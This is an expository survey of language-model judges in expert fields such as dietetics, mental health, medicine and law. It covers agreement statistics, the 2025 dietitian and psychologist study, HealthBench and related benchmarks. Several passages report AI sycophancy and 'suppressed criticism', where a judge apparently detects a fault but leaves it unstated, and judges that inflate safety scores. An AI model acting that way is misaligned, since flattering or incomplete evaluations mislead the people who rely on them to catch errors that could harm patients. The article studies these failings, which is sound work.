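# Limitations of Language-Model Judges in Expert Knowledge Tasks

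## How a language-model judge works and why it may miss expert errors

A language-model judge is a large language model that scores, compares or accepts text written by another model, called the evaluated model. Researchers usually call the practice "LLM-as-a-judge". They use it to rank chatbots on public leaderboards, to measure whether a new system improves on an old one, and sometimes to screen medical text before a patient reads it. The judge's reliability is most in doubt in fields such as medicine and law, where a wrong answer can be as well written as a right one and only a specialist will notice the error.

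### What a judge receives and returns

Most judges are ordinary chat models given a grading instruction. *A Survey on LLM-as-a-Judge* (Gu, Jiang and colleagues, 2024) writes the process as E ← P(x ⊕ C), where x is the item to assess, C is the surrounding context (mainly the prompt), ⊕ joins the two into one text, P is the language model and E is the resulting evaluation. The model therefore generates a verdict as it generates any other text, using the same stored knowledge it would use to answer the question itself. In the more detailed description in *LLMs-as-Judges* (Li, Dong and colleagues, 2024), the judge receives the item, the criteria, the type of evaluation and, optionally, a reference answer. It returns a result, often with an explanation and suggestions for improvement.

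In pairwise comparison, the judge sees two answers to the same question and picks the better one or declares a tie. In single scoring, it sees one answer and gives it a number, for example from 1 to 10. Zheng, Chiang and colleagues (2023) point out in *Judging LLM-as-a-Judge with MT-Bench and Chatbot Arena* that single scoring can miss subtle differences and that its scores may shift when the judge model changes, while pairwise comparison requires a number of pairs that grows with the square of the number of systems. Pairwise comparison has another weakness in expert fields, because the judge may still pick a winner when both answers recommend the same dangerous dose. The two formats can also disagree. Li and colleagues note that a judge may score one answer 5 and another 4, then fail to prefer the first when it sees them side by side.

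Rubric grading breaks the score into written criteria. It is common in medicine, where *LLM-as-a-Judge in Healthcare* (Li, Li and colleagues, 2026) reviewed 134 studies and found rubrics for factuality, completeness, safety and empathy, among other things. A rubric directs the judge to the right kind of fault, but the judge still needs medical knowledge to apply a criterion such as "the advice is safe for this patient".

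Grading against a reference answer, one known or taken to be correct, removes much of that burden because the judge only has to compare. Zheng and colleagues tested this with GPT-4 on ten maths questions, each with the answers in two orders. With the plain prompt, GPT-4 passed a wrong answer as correct in 14 of 20 trials. The failures fell to 6 when the prompt told it to solve the problem before grading, and to 3 when it had a reference solution. GPT-4 had produced the reference solution itself without seeing the answers, so in most of the failed trials it was already able to do the mathematics. However, *Judging Against the Reference*, a 2026 paper on question answering, found that judges tend to follow what they learned in training when the reference contradicts it. Many professional questions also have no single correct answer to use as a reference.

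### Why judges took over so much grading

Before language-model judges, automatic grading of free text mostly relied on BLEU and ROUGE, two formulas that count the words and phrases an output shares with a reference text. They are fast and repeatable but barely account for meaning. "You may eat grapefruit with this drug" and "You may not eat grapefruit with this drug" give opposite advice but differ by only one word. Human graders catch such differences, but they are slow and expensive, especially specialists.

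Zheng and colleagues reported that, excluding ties, GPT-4 agreed with human graders on 85% of comparisons, while the humans agreed with each other on 81%. The graders were 58 people, mostly graduate students, and the 80 questions covered writing, role-play, coding and general knowledge. The study measured how closely GPT-4 matched educated readers' judgments of chatbot answers and did not test professional knowledge.

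Researchers nonetheless adopted language-model judges quickly. In *What Are We Measuring in NLG?*, Yang, Feldhus and colleagues (2026) analysed 3,334 papers on text generation. Under 1% of the papers from before 2023 used judges, compared with 46% of those from 2025, when 43% used human evaluation. About 95% of the papers still used automatic metrics, so judges mostly supplemented the older formulas rather than replacing them. Only 16% of the 2025 papers checked the judge against people. In *Neither Valid nor Reliable?*, Chehbouni, Haddou and colleagues (2025) argue that this enthusiasm rests on untested assumptions, including the assumption that a judge can stand in for human judgement. In healthcare, Li and colleagues counted 7 studies in 2024 and 81 in 2025, and the most common judge was GPT-4o, a model from May 2024. Much of the evidence therefore describes judges several generations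 older than those now on sale.

In an expert knowledge task, telling a sound answer from a faulty one takes professional training. A person with that training, such as a registered dietitian, is a subject-matter expert. In *Limitations of the LLM-as-a-Judge Approach for Evaluating LLM Outputs*, Szymanski, Ziems and colleagues (2024) compared GPT-4 with dietitians and clinical psychologists. They attribute the difficulty of these tasks to clinical judgement, in which the expert weighs evidence, recognises patterns from practice and applies knowledge of current guidelines. A lay reader may not notice an inaccuracy, or may notice a dietary restriction without seeing why it matters.

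### What the agreement figures mean

The simplest way to test a judge is percent agreement, the share of items on which its verdict matches the expert's. This measure can mislead badly when most outputs are good. If an expert finds 10 faulty answers among 100 and the judge accepts all 100, the judge agrees with the expert on 90% of the answers but misses every faulty one.

Two other figures expose the problem. The true positive rate is the share of sound outputs that the judge accepts, here 90 of 90, or 100%. The true negative rate is the share of faulty outputs that it rejects, here 0 of 10. Cohen's kappa compresses the matter into one number by subtracting the agreement that chance would produce:

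κ = (p_o − p_e) / (1 − p_e)

where p_o is the observed agreement and p_e the agreement to expect if expert and judge each gave out their labels at their usual rates but independently. The expert accepts 90% and the judge 100%, so p_e is 0.9 × 1 + 0.1 × 0 = 0.9. Observed agreement is also 0.9, and kappa is zero.

A second judge might accept 81 of the 90 sound answers and reject 9 of the 10 faulty ones. It would have the same 90% agreement as the first judge, but a true negative rate of 90% and a kappa of about 0.59. The two judges would differ greatly in their risk to patients, and percent agreement would not show this difference.

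Kappa is also flawed because it depends on how common faults are. If the second judge kept both its rates at 90% but half the answers were faulty, its kappa would rise to 0.80 with no change in skill. *AdversaBench* (2026) explains that when one label dominates, kappa can fall sharply even though the raters largely agree on the hard cases. *Balanced Accuracy* (2025) argues that correcting for chance is irrelevant when the truth is known. That is right for tests with fixed answers, but kappa remains useful in comparisons with experts, who also disagree among themselves, if the two rates are reported with it.

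Norman, Rivera and Hughes (2026), in *Reliability without Validity*, tested 21 judges, including models released up to early 2026, and found that 85% agreement on the question set of Zheng and colleagues corresponded to a kappa of about 0.48. If the graders used two labels equally often, correcting for chance alone would turn 85% agreement into a kappa of 0.70, so part of the gap between the two measures probably comes from ties, which the agreement figure leaves out.

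A judge is lenient if it accepts outputs it should reject, whatever the cause. In *SLMJury* (2026), a test of small judges, the three best made roughly 60–65% of their mistakes by accepting a wrong answer.

### Three explanations for a wrong verdict

In pre-training, a model learns to predict the next word across an enormous body of text. Most of its factual knowledge and many of its errors come from this stage. For example, if the text often repeats an outdated dietary rule, the model is likely to learn it. Developers draw on overlapping sources, so models from different companies can pick up the same mistake. Developers then use preference tuning to train the model towards answers that people or other models preferred. The best-known method is reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), which uses ratings of answers as the training signal. The raters are mostly lay people, as Szymanski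 and colleagues observe. They cannot penalise an error they do not see, and if they like to hear agreement, the training rewards it. This can lead to sycophancy, where the model agrees with a stated or implied view even when that makes its answer less accurate.

Suppose, then, that a judge approves a diet plan with a harmful recommendation in it. It may simply lack the knowledge, as a layperson would. It may have learned the same falsehood as the evaluated model, so that the harmful line matches what the judge has stored as correct. Or it may have the knowledge to detect the fault and still not state it, which is suppressed criticism. (Position bias, a preference for an answer because of where it stands in the prompt, and length bias, a preference for longer answers, are separate problems, since they involve features that have nothing to do with whether the answer is right.)

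The three explanations predict different results once an experimenter questions the judge outside the grading task.

| Explanation | Judge answers the original question itself | Judge answers, in a new session, whether the output contains this fault | Remedy that should work |
|---|---|---|---|
| Missing knowledge | Wrong, often differently from run to run | Misses it or guesses | Reference answer, or a better-informed judge |
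| Shared error | Wrong in the same way as the evaluated model | Endorses the faulty claim | Equally able judge with different errors |
| Suppressed criticism | Right | Identifies the fault | Instructions or training that favour stating faults |

The first two rows are the hardest to tell apart, because a shared error is also a gap in knowledge. The sign of a shared error is that models choose the same wrong answer. If a question has four equally tempting wrong options, two models that err independently will choose the same one a quarter of the time, so a higher rate points to correlated errors. But real wrong options are seldom equally tempting, and even unrelated models may choose the same one because of how the question is written. *Decision Models vs. LLMs as Rubric Judges* (2026) found correlated errors in two different kinds of judge. It lists shared training as one possible cause, along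 with overly literal reading, unstated grading conventions, reluctance to give top marks and disagreement among the human raters, but its data could not separate these causes. A stronger test would change only the judge's training data.

A judge can also appear to suppress criticism when it has missed the error. Zheng and colleagues found that GPT-4 misgraded an elementary maths problem that it solved correctly when asked separately, and they concluded that the answers it was shown had misled it. Even when told to solve the problem first, it often copied the mistake in those answers. A correct answer to the question alone therefore does not prove that the judge noticed the error and kept quiet. The second test in the table addresses this by asking the judge about the error with the faulty text in view.

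Xu (2026), in *Cherry-pick Override*, ran a test of this kind on general fact-checking. The judges received claims with evidence on both sides and could answer "conflicting". On 150 such claims, OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Terra gave a one-sided verdict 44 times and Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 5 did so 45 times. Xu then asked each model, in a new session that did not mention the verdict, whether the evidence contained both support and refutation, and required quotations for each. Terra recognised the conflict in 29 of its 44 cases and Sonnet in 28 of its 45, about two thirds. On one-sided claims that they had judged correctly, they reported a conflict only 7.5% and 11.6% of the time respectively, so they were not answering yes every time. They apparently missed the conflict in the remaining third, so a single judge can fail on the same task both by missing a conflict and by giving a one-sided verdict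 on a conflict it can recognise. Two other models failed Xu's validity check for this follow-up question, so their results are inconclusive.

Even for the first two, the experiment shows only that the models could recognise the conflict when a question pointed them to it. It also doesn't establish preference tuning as the cause. Another possible cause, which Xu mentions, is that ordinary training and testing reward guessing confidently over admitting uncertainty.

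It is also unclear how well evidence about sycophancy applies to judging. In *It's Not Always Sycophancy*, Guo, Yan and colleagues (2026) repeatedly asked seven models the same multiple-choice questions, then proposed a new, wrong option and counted how often each model switched. On economics questions, OpenAI's GPT-5.4 switched in 5.5% of cases where its repeated answers had all been identical and in 21.9% of cases where they had varied. On medical diagnosis, the figures were 16.6% and 18.1%. Guo and colleagues attribute switching after identical answers to preference tuning, and the extra switching after varied answers to gaps in knowledge. But they did not check whether the first answer was correct, and a model can give the same wrong answer every time. *Why LLMs Give In* (2026) uses a stricter design in its multi-turn medical trials, keeping only those in which the model first answered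 correctly and then presenting it with a physician-validated false claim.

In all these trials someone pushes back on the model, whereas a judge usually reads a finished text and has no user to please. Kim and Khashabi (2025), in *Challenging the Evaluator*, found that models endorsed a counterargument more readily when it came as a user's follow-up than when they evaluated both positions at once. Rates of sycophancy in conversation may therefore overstate how often a judge withholds criticism.

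How an experimenter scores the output also determines whether suppressed criticism shows up. In *Do Senior Agents Do Their Job?*, Xie, Zhang and colleagues (2026) planted a false procedural fact in one lawyer's argument and had eight models write court rulings. Only 2.9% of the rulings repeated the falsehood as true. A ruling that doesn't mention the error also doesn't repeat it, so Xie and colleagues recorded silence and open correction separately. An experimenter can't make that distinction if the judge returns only a score.

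## The 2025 study with dietitians and psychologists

Szymanski and colleagues compared a language-model judge with subject-matter experts in dietetics and mental health. Their paper appeared as a preprint in October 2024 and at a conference on user interfaces in March 2025. Their main finding was that GPT-4 agreed with the experts less often than the experts agreed with each other. Work on clinical judges still cites the study as a warning. For example, *Using LLM-as-a-Judge/Jury to Advance Scalable, Clinically-Validated Safety Evaluations of Model Responses* (2026) repeats the study's advice to keep human judges where a task needs trained expertise. That paper concerns chatbot replies to people with signs of psychosis. But the 2025 study is small, and its design does not reveal why the judge and the experts disagreed.

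### How the comparison worked

Szymanski and colleagues used 25 instructions in each field, each a request that someone might give a chatbot. Two OpenAI models, GPT-4o and GPT-3.5-turbo, answered them. Ten registered dietitians compared the dietetics answers, and ten clinical psychologists compared the mental health answers. The experts gave an overall preference and answered "aspect questions" about particular qualities that matter in their field.

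GPT-4, also from OpenAI, judged the same pairs under two conditions: with a plain grading prompt, and with that prompt plus an expert persona, an instruction to judge as a professional in the field would. GPT-4 dates from 2023 and predates GPT-4o, one of the two models it judged. All three models are now several generations behind current ones.

The prompt asked for the "human-preferred" answer, which may differ from the one a dietitian would consider safe or correct. A judge that picked the answer most people would like was therefore following its instructions, even where the experts disagreed. The prompt also asked for two or three sentences of reasons after the choice. Because a language model generates text in order, those reasons could not have influenced the choice.

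### Agreement with experts and lay users

| Overall preference | Dietetics | Mental health |
|---|---|---|
| Plain judge and experts | 64% | 60% |
| Judge with expert persona and experts | 68% | 64% |
| Experts with each other | 75% | 72% |

The abstract gives only the figures for the persona condition, the better of the two. *Evaluation Workflows for Large Language Models (LLMs) that Integrate Domain Expertise* (Szymanski, 2025), a summary of doctoral research for the March 2025 conference, gives the same two numbers, but its wording swaps the fields they belong to.

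In a follow-up, lay users agreed with the plain judge 80% of the time. On these figures, GPT-4 agreed more often with lay users than with professionals.

Correcting for chance agreement lowers all of these figures. If everyone chose each answer equally often, the kappa between the plain judge and the experts would be 0.28 in dietetics and 0.20 in mental health. The kappa among the experts would be 0.50 in dietetics and 0.44 in mental health, and the kappa between the lay users and the judge would be 0.60.

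The 85% agreement that Zheng and colleagues found on general questions is a poor benchmark for these results because it excludes ties. With ties included, the human graders in that study agreed with each other on about 63% of comparisons, according to *MindTailor* (2026). The experts' agreement with each other is a better benchmark because it is based on the same instructions and answers.

Agreement also varied from one aspect question to another. With 25 instructions per field, each agreement percentage is uncertain by nearly 20 points in either direction, and by more if a question applied to only some of the instructions. The variation therefore can't establish which qualities GPT-4 judges well, but it is a reason to examine aspects separately in a larger study.

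### How much 25 instructions can show

The expert persona raised agreement by four percentage points in both dietetics and mental health. With 25 instructions in each field, that may be a net gain of only one verdict per field, which is too small to show that the persona helped.

This reading assumes that Szymanski and colleagues counted instructions, for instance by comparing the judge's choice on each one with that of most experts. They do not say whether they did this or compared the judge's choice with each expert's rating separately, but the percentages suggest that they counted instructions. All five figures for the judge's agreement with experts or lay users are multiples of four, as any percentage of 25 instructions must be. Five unrelated whole-number percentages would all be multiples of four only about once in a thousand times. The 75% agreement among dietitians is not a multiple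 of four, so it must come from a different count, perhaps an average over pairs of dietitians.

If each instruction counts as one observation, the margins of error are wide. The 95% interval around the plain judge's 64% in dietetics runs from about 45% to 80%, and the interval around its 60% in mental health runs from about 41% to 77%. Both intervals include the rate at which the experts agreed with each other.

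Yet Szymanski and colleagues also report a chi-squared test with a p-value below 0.0001, meaning that chance alone would produce so large a difference less than once in 10,000 times. They do not state what the test counted either. If it took the experts' agreement with each other as its benchmark, the formula would be

χ² = n(p − p₀)² / (p₀(1 − p₀))

where n is the number of observations, p is the judge's agreement with the experts and p₀ is the benchmark. With n = 25, the plain judge's χ² is 1.6 in dietetics and 1.8 in mental health, and the p-value is about 0.2 in both. To get below 0.0001 takes roughly 250 observations, which is the number of ratings if all ten experts in a field rated all 25 instructions. The test therefore seems to have used ratings where the percentages used instructions. The gaps that remain with the persona miss the threshold on either count. With 250 ratings their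 p-values are about 0.01 and 0.005.

The 250 ratings are also not independent. GPT-4 gave one verdict per instruction, so if it picked an answer that all ten dietitians disliked, it disagreed with ten ratings at once. Because the experts often agreed with each other, they tended to match the judge or differ from it together. A standard correction for this overlap reduces the 250 ratings to the equivalent of about 50 independent ones and raises the plain judge's p-values to about 0.08 in dietetics and 0.05 in mental health. The gap has the same direction and nearly the same size in both fields, and pooling the two fields gives a p-value of about 0.01. This is decent evidence that the plain GPT-4 judge fell short of the experts, but it is far weaker than the published test suggests, and it treats the benchmark as exact. With the persona, the pooled p-value is about 0.08.

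The shortfall could also be larger than it appears, depending on how agreement was counted. If the 64% in dietetics is the judge's agreement with the majority of dietitians, the fair comparison is how often a single dietitian agrees with that majority. A majority is easier to match than a random colleague, because one person's odd choices don't affect it much. If pairs of dietitians agree 75% of the time, a typical dietitian should match the majority between 75% and 85% of the time. The judge's shortfall could then be as large as about 20 points instead of 11.

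*The Alien Space of Science* (2026) explains its counting more clearly in a test of a GPT-5.5 judge on research reports. Five experts judged each of ten pairs, and the judge matched 68% of their 50 verdicts (interval 54–80%, allowing for the small number of pairs). GPT-4's best result with the dietitians was also 68%, but that figure is a good result in the 2026 test because the experts agreed with each other only 58% of the time.

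### Harmful advice the judge did not mention

Szymanski and colleagues also compared the reasons that the experts and the judge gave. The experts flagged some advice as harmful or inaccurate when GPT-4 did not. This difference matters more than the agreement rates for anyone using a judge to screen medical text, because two evaluators can choose the same answer even if only one notices that it could hurt a patient.

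The comparison of reasons does not measure how often this happened, though. The verdicts cannot provide a true negative rate either, because GPT-4 only had to prefer one answer, not reject any. If it chose the less harmful of two bad answers, its choice was right even if its explanation ignored the harm.

The explanations also don't reliably show what GPT-4 had detected. Two or three sentences leave room for the main reason and perhaps one more, and asking a model to justify its choice is unlikely to elicit the faults of the answer it chose. When an explanation doesn't mention a dangerous recommendation, GPT-4 may have lacked the relevant knowledge, shared the answer's error, or detected the problem and left it out. Szymanski and colleagues did not question GPT-4 about the flagged passages in a new session.

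### Why GPT-4 may have sided with lay users

Szymanski and colleagues suggest that preference tuning on lay people's ratings may explain the result. Such tuning would lead to higher agreement with lay users than with experts, as the study found (80% versus 60–64%).

Several other explanations also predict this resemblance. GPT-4 and the lay users may have lacked the same professional knowledge, and so relied on what a non-specialist can assess, such as whether an answer is clear and complete. The prompt may also have produced some of the resemblance, since it asked for the human-preferred answer. The difference is also small, amounting to four or five instructions if the lay users compared the same 25 pairs. Testing the role of preference tuning would require comparing versions of one model from before and after the tuning, and this study had only the finished GPT-4.

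Szymanski's summary describes a related project in which experts, lay users and language models each wrote criteria for evaluating outputs. The experts' criteria were instructional, based on facts and concerned with long-term effects. Lay users emphasized clarity and usability, while the models' criteria focused on the immediate requirements of the task. This suggests another possibility, that a judge model may contain a relevant fact but give it little weight because its criteria emphasize something else. Tuning could cause this, but so equally could the instructions, in which case a more specific rubric would fix it.

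Their other conjecture is that dietary advice in books and on the web is full of contradictions, and a model trained on it may have learned claims that current guidelines reject. This is plausible, but it isn't evidence of a shared error. A model trained on both sides of a dispute may give unstable answers, which looks more like missing knowledge. Models will reliably make the same mistake only if the false version dominates the text they all learned from. The agreement figures give the conjecture little support. If conflicting dietary text were the main problem, GPT-4 should have fallen further behind the experts in dietetics than in mental health, but the gap was 11 points in dietetics and 12 in mental health.

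The judge and both evaluated models came from OpenAI and probably had similar training data and tuning methods, which makes a shared error even harder to detect. Without an equally able judge from another developer, there is no way to tell whether GPT-4 missed an error because OpenAI's models had it in common or because any model of that period would have missed it. Even a judge from another developer would have been an imperfect control, because developers train on much of the same text.

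The study therefore measured how often GPT-4, the experts and the lay users preferred the same answers, and what reasons the experts and the judge gave. It did not measure how much the models' training data overlapped, whether the models made the same mistakes when answering alone, or whether GPT-4 held back criticisms it could have made.

### Results with newer judges

No one seems to have repeated the study with its original instructions and judges from 2026. The follow-up by three of its authors, *Key Considerations for Domain Expert Involvement in LLM Design and Evaluation* (Szymanski, Anuyah and colleagues, 2026), is an ethnography of how experts take part in building language-model systems. There is some reason to expect stronger judges to do better. On research ideas, for example, *InsightPro* (2026) found that agreement with experts rose with the strength of the judge, up to GPT-6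 Astra, which agreed with the experts about as closely as they agreed with each other.

*What Users Cannot See* (Chi, Ganesan and colleagues, 2026) is the closest comparable study in mental health. OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Luna replied to Reddit posts by people who were venting or seeking advice, and two judges from other companies, Claude Sonnet 5 and Qwen3.8-Max, rated the replies. The rubric covered soothing the user, reframing the situation, and endorsing the user's own account of it. Two clinically trained raters from a university counselling programme applied the same rubric to 60 of the replies, and 94 lay people used a simplified version. The table gives weighted kappa, which counts large disagreements more heavily than small ones.

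| Agreement (weighted kappa) | Soothing | Reframing | Endorsing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Between the two experts | 0.80 | 0.69 | 0.40 |
| Each judge with the experts' average | 0.67–0.72 | 0.65–0.71 | 0.63–0.65 |
| Lay average with the experts' average | 0.53 | 0.51 | 0.41 |
| Lay average with each judge | 0.40–0.42 | 0.30–0.39 | 0.34–0.40 |

Both judges were closer to the experts than to the lay raters, the reverse of the pattern in the 2025 study. Part of the difference is noise in the lay ratings. Individual lay raters hardly agreed with each other, particularly on endorsement, and an average of about three such ratings cannot match anything closely. As Chi and colleagues point out, averaging the two experts' ratings also removes some of their individual quirks, so the judges' results on endorsement look better than they should when compared with the agreement between the experts. The judges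 also had to identify defined behaviours, which is easier to specify than choosing the better answer overall.

Even so, these results count against a simple form of the tuning explanation. Commercial chat models are normally preference-tuned, yet these judges still detected things that lay people overlook. *LLM Judges Can Encode More About Summary Quality Than Their Scores Report* (2026) found the same pattern for summaries, with its judges, Gemma 3 and Qwen 3.5, agreeing more with experts than with crowd workers on every criterion except fluency.

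Chi and colleagues do support one premise of that explanation, that lay raters can reward a fault they don't see. The lay majority detected only 18 of the 30 instances of endorsement that both experts had marked. GPT-5.6 endorsed users' interpretations more and reframed them less when playing a friend than when playing a therapist, yet the lay raters found the two about equally helpful, at 2.87 and 2.78 on a scale from 0 to 4. Tuning a model on such helpfulness ratings would do little to discourage endorsement.

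For *IndoNutriQA* (2026), Fatyanosa, Erliana and colleagues had one registered dietitian and two nutritionists score 50 model answers about Indonesian patients. The main judge was GPT-4o-mini, a small model from 2024. Its weighted kappa with the experts was 0.71 for factual accuracy and 0.62 for completeness, compared with 0.78 and 0.75 between the experts. For clinical safety it was 0.13, but the experts reached only 0.16 with each other, so there was barely a common standard for the judge to match. The judge's scores were still too high on average. A second judge from a different company, Claude Haiku 4.5, also rated safety well above the experts' consensus, so the high scores were not limited to OpenAI's models.

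The experts also found unsupported additions in five of the 50 answers, none of which GPT-4o-mini had labelled as a hallucination. Two of these answers described a trend of weight loss in a patient whose record contained no weight history, and the judge gave them 4 out of 5 for factual accuracy and 5 for safety. Fatyanosa and colleagues attribute the failure to the judge comparing each answer with a reference answer without having the patient's record. More dietary knowledge would therefore not have helped it detect the invention. When an expert notices a fault that a judge misses, it is worth checking first whether both had the same documents.

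Other recent work in mental health has mixed findings on safety. *When Can We Trust LLMs in Mental Health?* (2025) compared four judges with experts across 70,000 ratings. The judges systematically inflated scores. They were reliable on qualities such as guidance and informativeness, but less so on empathy and safety. In *Exploring Safety Alignment Evaluation of LLMs in Chinese Mental Health Dialogues* (2025), a manual analysis found several kinds of lenient error, and misjudgments were most frequent when the user expressed suicidal intentions. The paper suggests that the judge had seen too few such conversations in training, which would mean it lacked knowledge rather than being reluctant to criticise.

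Not all judges in the field are lenient, however. In *MHSafeEval* (2026), a judge flagged 92–95% of the counsellor replies that experts considered harmful. Its overall agreement with the experts was 78–87%, but kappa was only 0.33–0.39, which suggests that it also flagged many replies the experts considered harmless.

The psychosis study obtained better results with criteria that clinicians had helped write for that condition. Its best single judge, a Gemini model, reached a kappa of 0.75 (*aipsy-judge*, 2026). The study also discusses earlier mental-health work in which judges hardly agreed with human raters, and suggests that the cause may have been a ten-point scale and criteria too broad to fit any particular condition. The instruction given to GPT-4 in 2024, to pick the answer humans preferred, was even broader.

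## Other comparisons with experts in medicine, law and technical work

Szymanski and colleagues asked GPT-4 which of two answers people would prefer. Most later studies asked the judge narrower questions, such as whether an answer meets a written criterion, and in many of them the judge agreed with an expert about as often as a second expert did. Some judges still failed badly, with the worst failure in law. The results are hard to compare because experts agree with each other almost perfectly on some tasks and poorly on others.

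### The physician check of HealthBench

HealthBench, which OpenAI released in 2025, scores models' answers in health conversations against written criteria. A grader model, GPT-4.1, decides whether an answer meets each criterion. To check the grader, OpenAI had physicians make the same decisions for 34 of the criteria. *Decomposing Physician Disagreement in HealthBench* (Borgohain and Mariathas, 2026) counts 60,896 decisions by 186 physicians on 29,511 cases, where a case is one criterion applied to one answer. In 94% of the cases, exactly two physicians gave a decision.

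OpenAI measured agreement with macro-F1. For each of the two labels, "met" and "not met",

F1 = 2a / (2a + b)

where a is the number of cases to which both raters gave the label and b is the number to which only one of them did. Macro-F1 is the average of the two F1 scores, so the rarer label counts as much as the common one. Two raters who guess independently, using the labels at the same rates, score about 0.5.

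GPT-4.1 scored 0.709 against the physicians. *MeditronFO* (2026) repeated the check with a newer grader, Google's Gemma-4-31B, which scored 0.698. The paper also compared each physician with the others who had rated the same case, and the physicians scored 0.672. Both models therefore matched the physicians slightly better than the physicians matched each other.

The physicians' own figure is low, however, mainly because they often disagree about faults. They marked 77% of decisions as "met" and disagreed on 22.5% of cases. Out of every 100 decisions, 23 were therefore "not met", and the other physician disagreed with about 11 of those, so a second physician confirmed a reported fault only about half the time. A grader can match the physicians on this measure and still miss many faults that one of them reported.

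The result also varies by sample. *JHealthBench-L* (2026), a Japanese version of the benchmark, tested English-language graders on 52 cases from OpenAI's physician data. The graders scored 0.667–0.674, while the physicians scored 0.728 against each other on the same cases. Two physicians agreed on 75.6% of 911 Japanese items, with a kappa of 0.51.

Two graders can match physicians about equally well and still produce different benchmark scores. *MeditronFO* compared its grades for one model, gpt-oss-120b, with the grades that OpenAI had published. The new grader's score was 6.4 points lower on one part of HealthBench but higher on the full set, so no single correction would make the two graders' scores agree. In *Benchmarks Are Not Validation*, Payzun, Demirtaş and colleagues (2026), who check AI systems for financial institutions, recommend calibrating each judge against examples that people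 have rated, because a 4 from one judge may mean the same as a 2 from another.

### Experts' own disagreement as a benchmark

Other studies have compared language-model judges with experts in other kinds of professional work. *PRBench* (2025) covers law and finance, *FinResearchBench II* (2026) covers financial research, and *ProfBench*, by Wang, Jung and colleagues (2025), covers physics, chemistry, finance and consulting. In all three, the judge decides whether a text meets a list of written criteria. In *MKA* (2026), the judge does the same for professional tasks with checkable results, such as a computed value or a required field. In *SycoEval-EM* (2026), physicians and judges decided whether a model gave in to a patient's demands in simulated emergency-care conversations. *GDPval*, by Patwardhan, Dias and colleagues at OpenAI (2025), instead compares a model's work with a professional's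 in 44 occupations to decide which is better.

| Study | Judge | Experts per item | Judge with experts | Experts with each other |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| HealthBench check | GPT-4.1 | Usually 2 | Macro-F1 0.709 | Macro-F1 0.672 |
| *PRBench* | GPT-4.1 | 2 | Kappa 0.605 | Kappa 0.589 |
| *FinResearchBench II* | Panel of three models | 3 | Kappa 0.694 | Kappa 0.622 |
| *SycoEval-EM* | Panel of three models | 2 | Kappa 0.936 and 0.957 | Kappa 0.936 |
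| *MKA* | AI agent | 3 | Kappa 0.911 | Kappa 0.996 |
| Wang and colleagues | Gemini 2.5 Pro | 1, and 2 more on a sample | Macro-F1 0.792 | Kappa 0.912 |
| Patwardhan and colleagues | Grader based on GPT-5 | 3 | 65.7% | 70.8% |

A judge can agree with experts more often than they agree with each other, although researchers often call the experts' agreement a ceiling. Suppose that each item has two possible verdicts and that every expert independently gives the majority verdict 85% of the time. Two experts then agree on 0.85² + 0.15², or 74.5%, of the items, while a judge that always gave the majority verdict would agree with any one expert on 85%. Exceeding the experts' figure therefore shows that a judge's verdicts are typical of the profession, not that they are better than an expert's. Where most experts are wrong, a judge raises its agreement with them by making the same error.

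LLM judges can miss a minority view among experts, as a study of Thai bar-exam essays shows. In *A Two-Phase Stability Study of LLM Judges and Bar Council Examiners*, Akarajaradwong and Chaksangchaichot (2026) gave the same 15 answers to three trained examiners and 26 judge models, along with the question, the official grading regulation and a model answer. On the ten answers where the regulation settled the marking, all 29 raters gave similar scores. On the contested answers, one examiner read the regulation differently from the other two. None of the judge models reproduced that reading, and 22 scored in or near the other two examiners' range. A developer who chooses a judge for its agreement with such a panel will lose the minority view, even if it is legitimate.

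Averaging the experts' scores also hides their disagreements. In an evaluation of *SteuerLLM*, a model for German tax law, three evaluators with a background in tax law all agreed on only 3 of 20 statements (*SteuerLLM*, 2026). The judge's scores nonetheless had a rank correlation of 0.72 with the evaluators' average over 59 statements. This is good evidence that the judge can follow the evaluators' general opinion, but a taxpayer's adviser would still have to settle the points on which they disagreed.

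Some of the experts' disagreement comes from the test. Borgohain and Mariathas found that differences in how strictly physicians graded explained only 2.4% of the variation in the HealthBench labels. Physicians disagreed on 28.0% of cases where the conversation was ambiguous or lacked information, compared with 13.4% where the only uncertainty was an open medical question and 13.2% where there was no uncertainty. Supplying the missing facts might therefore raise the experts' agreement and make the test harder for a judge to pass, though ambiguous or missing information explains only about 3% of the variation in disagreement.

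For *An evidence-traceable benchmark of clinical reasoning in large language models* (2026), three chief physicians marked the criteria for 159 answers. The language-model judge passes if its macro-F1 is at least the lower quartile of the physicians' scores, or if its 95% confidence interval includes their mean. The second condition is easier to meet in a small study, because a smaller sample gives a wider interval.

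### Facts and professional judgement

Judges do best where the expert only has to check whether something is there. In *MKA*, the judge agreed with human raters on 96.2% of the checks and the raters agreed with each other on 99.8%, which the paper describes as reaching 96.4% of the human level. The gap looks larger when measured by disagreement, which was 3.8% between the judge and a rater and 0.2% between raters. The judge's kappa of 0.91 is still much higher than most judges reach on medical or legal criteria.

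In *SycoEval-EM*, the panel of judges agreed almost perfectly with each of two physicians on the clear-cut question of whether the model had given in to the patient. It agreed less with them on the subtler question of whether a reply was evasive. The physicians labelled 5 and 10 of the 95 conversations as avoidance, while the panel never used that label. The panel classed 56% of the replies as appropriate rejections, compared with 49% and 44% for the physicians, so it apparently counted some evasive replies as proper refusals.

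Expert disagreement can't explain the judges' shortfall in *ProfBench*. Specialists with a doctorate, an MBA or equivalent experience wrote 15 to 60 criteria for each task, such as whether a report on a vaccine fund states that breaching its liquidity policy could hurt its credit rating. When two more specialists marked 1,127 of the decisions again, kappa was 0.912. If the two labels are about equally common, that corresponds to a macro-F1 of roughly 0.96, far above the best judge's 0.79. *PRBench* also used detailed criteria, but its experts reached a kappa of only 0.59. A judge of the same ability could therefore look as good as an expert in *PRBench* and clearly worse in *ProfBench*.

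Wang and colleagues also give results by field. Gemini 2.5 Pro scored 0.87 in physics and 0.83 in consulting, but only 0.72 in finance and 0.70 in chemistry. No judge scored higher in chemistry, where the stronger models from OpenAI, Anthropic, xAI and DeepSeek all scored between about 0.66 and 0.70. A common limit like this would appear if the models shared the same errors, if they all lacked the same knowledge, or if some of the chemistry criteria were unclear to anyone who had not written them. The judges saw the answer and the criterion but not the original question, because the criteria were meant to stand on their own. Macro-F1 alone cannot distinguish these explanations, which would require the judges' individual verdicts and a way to find out which chemistry facts each model knew.

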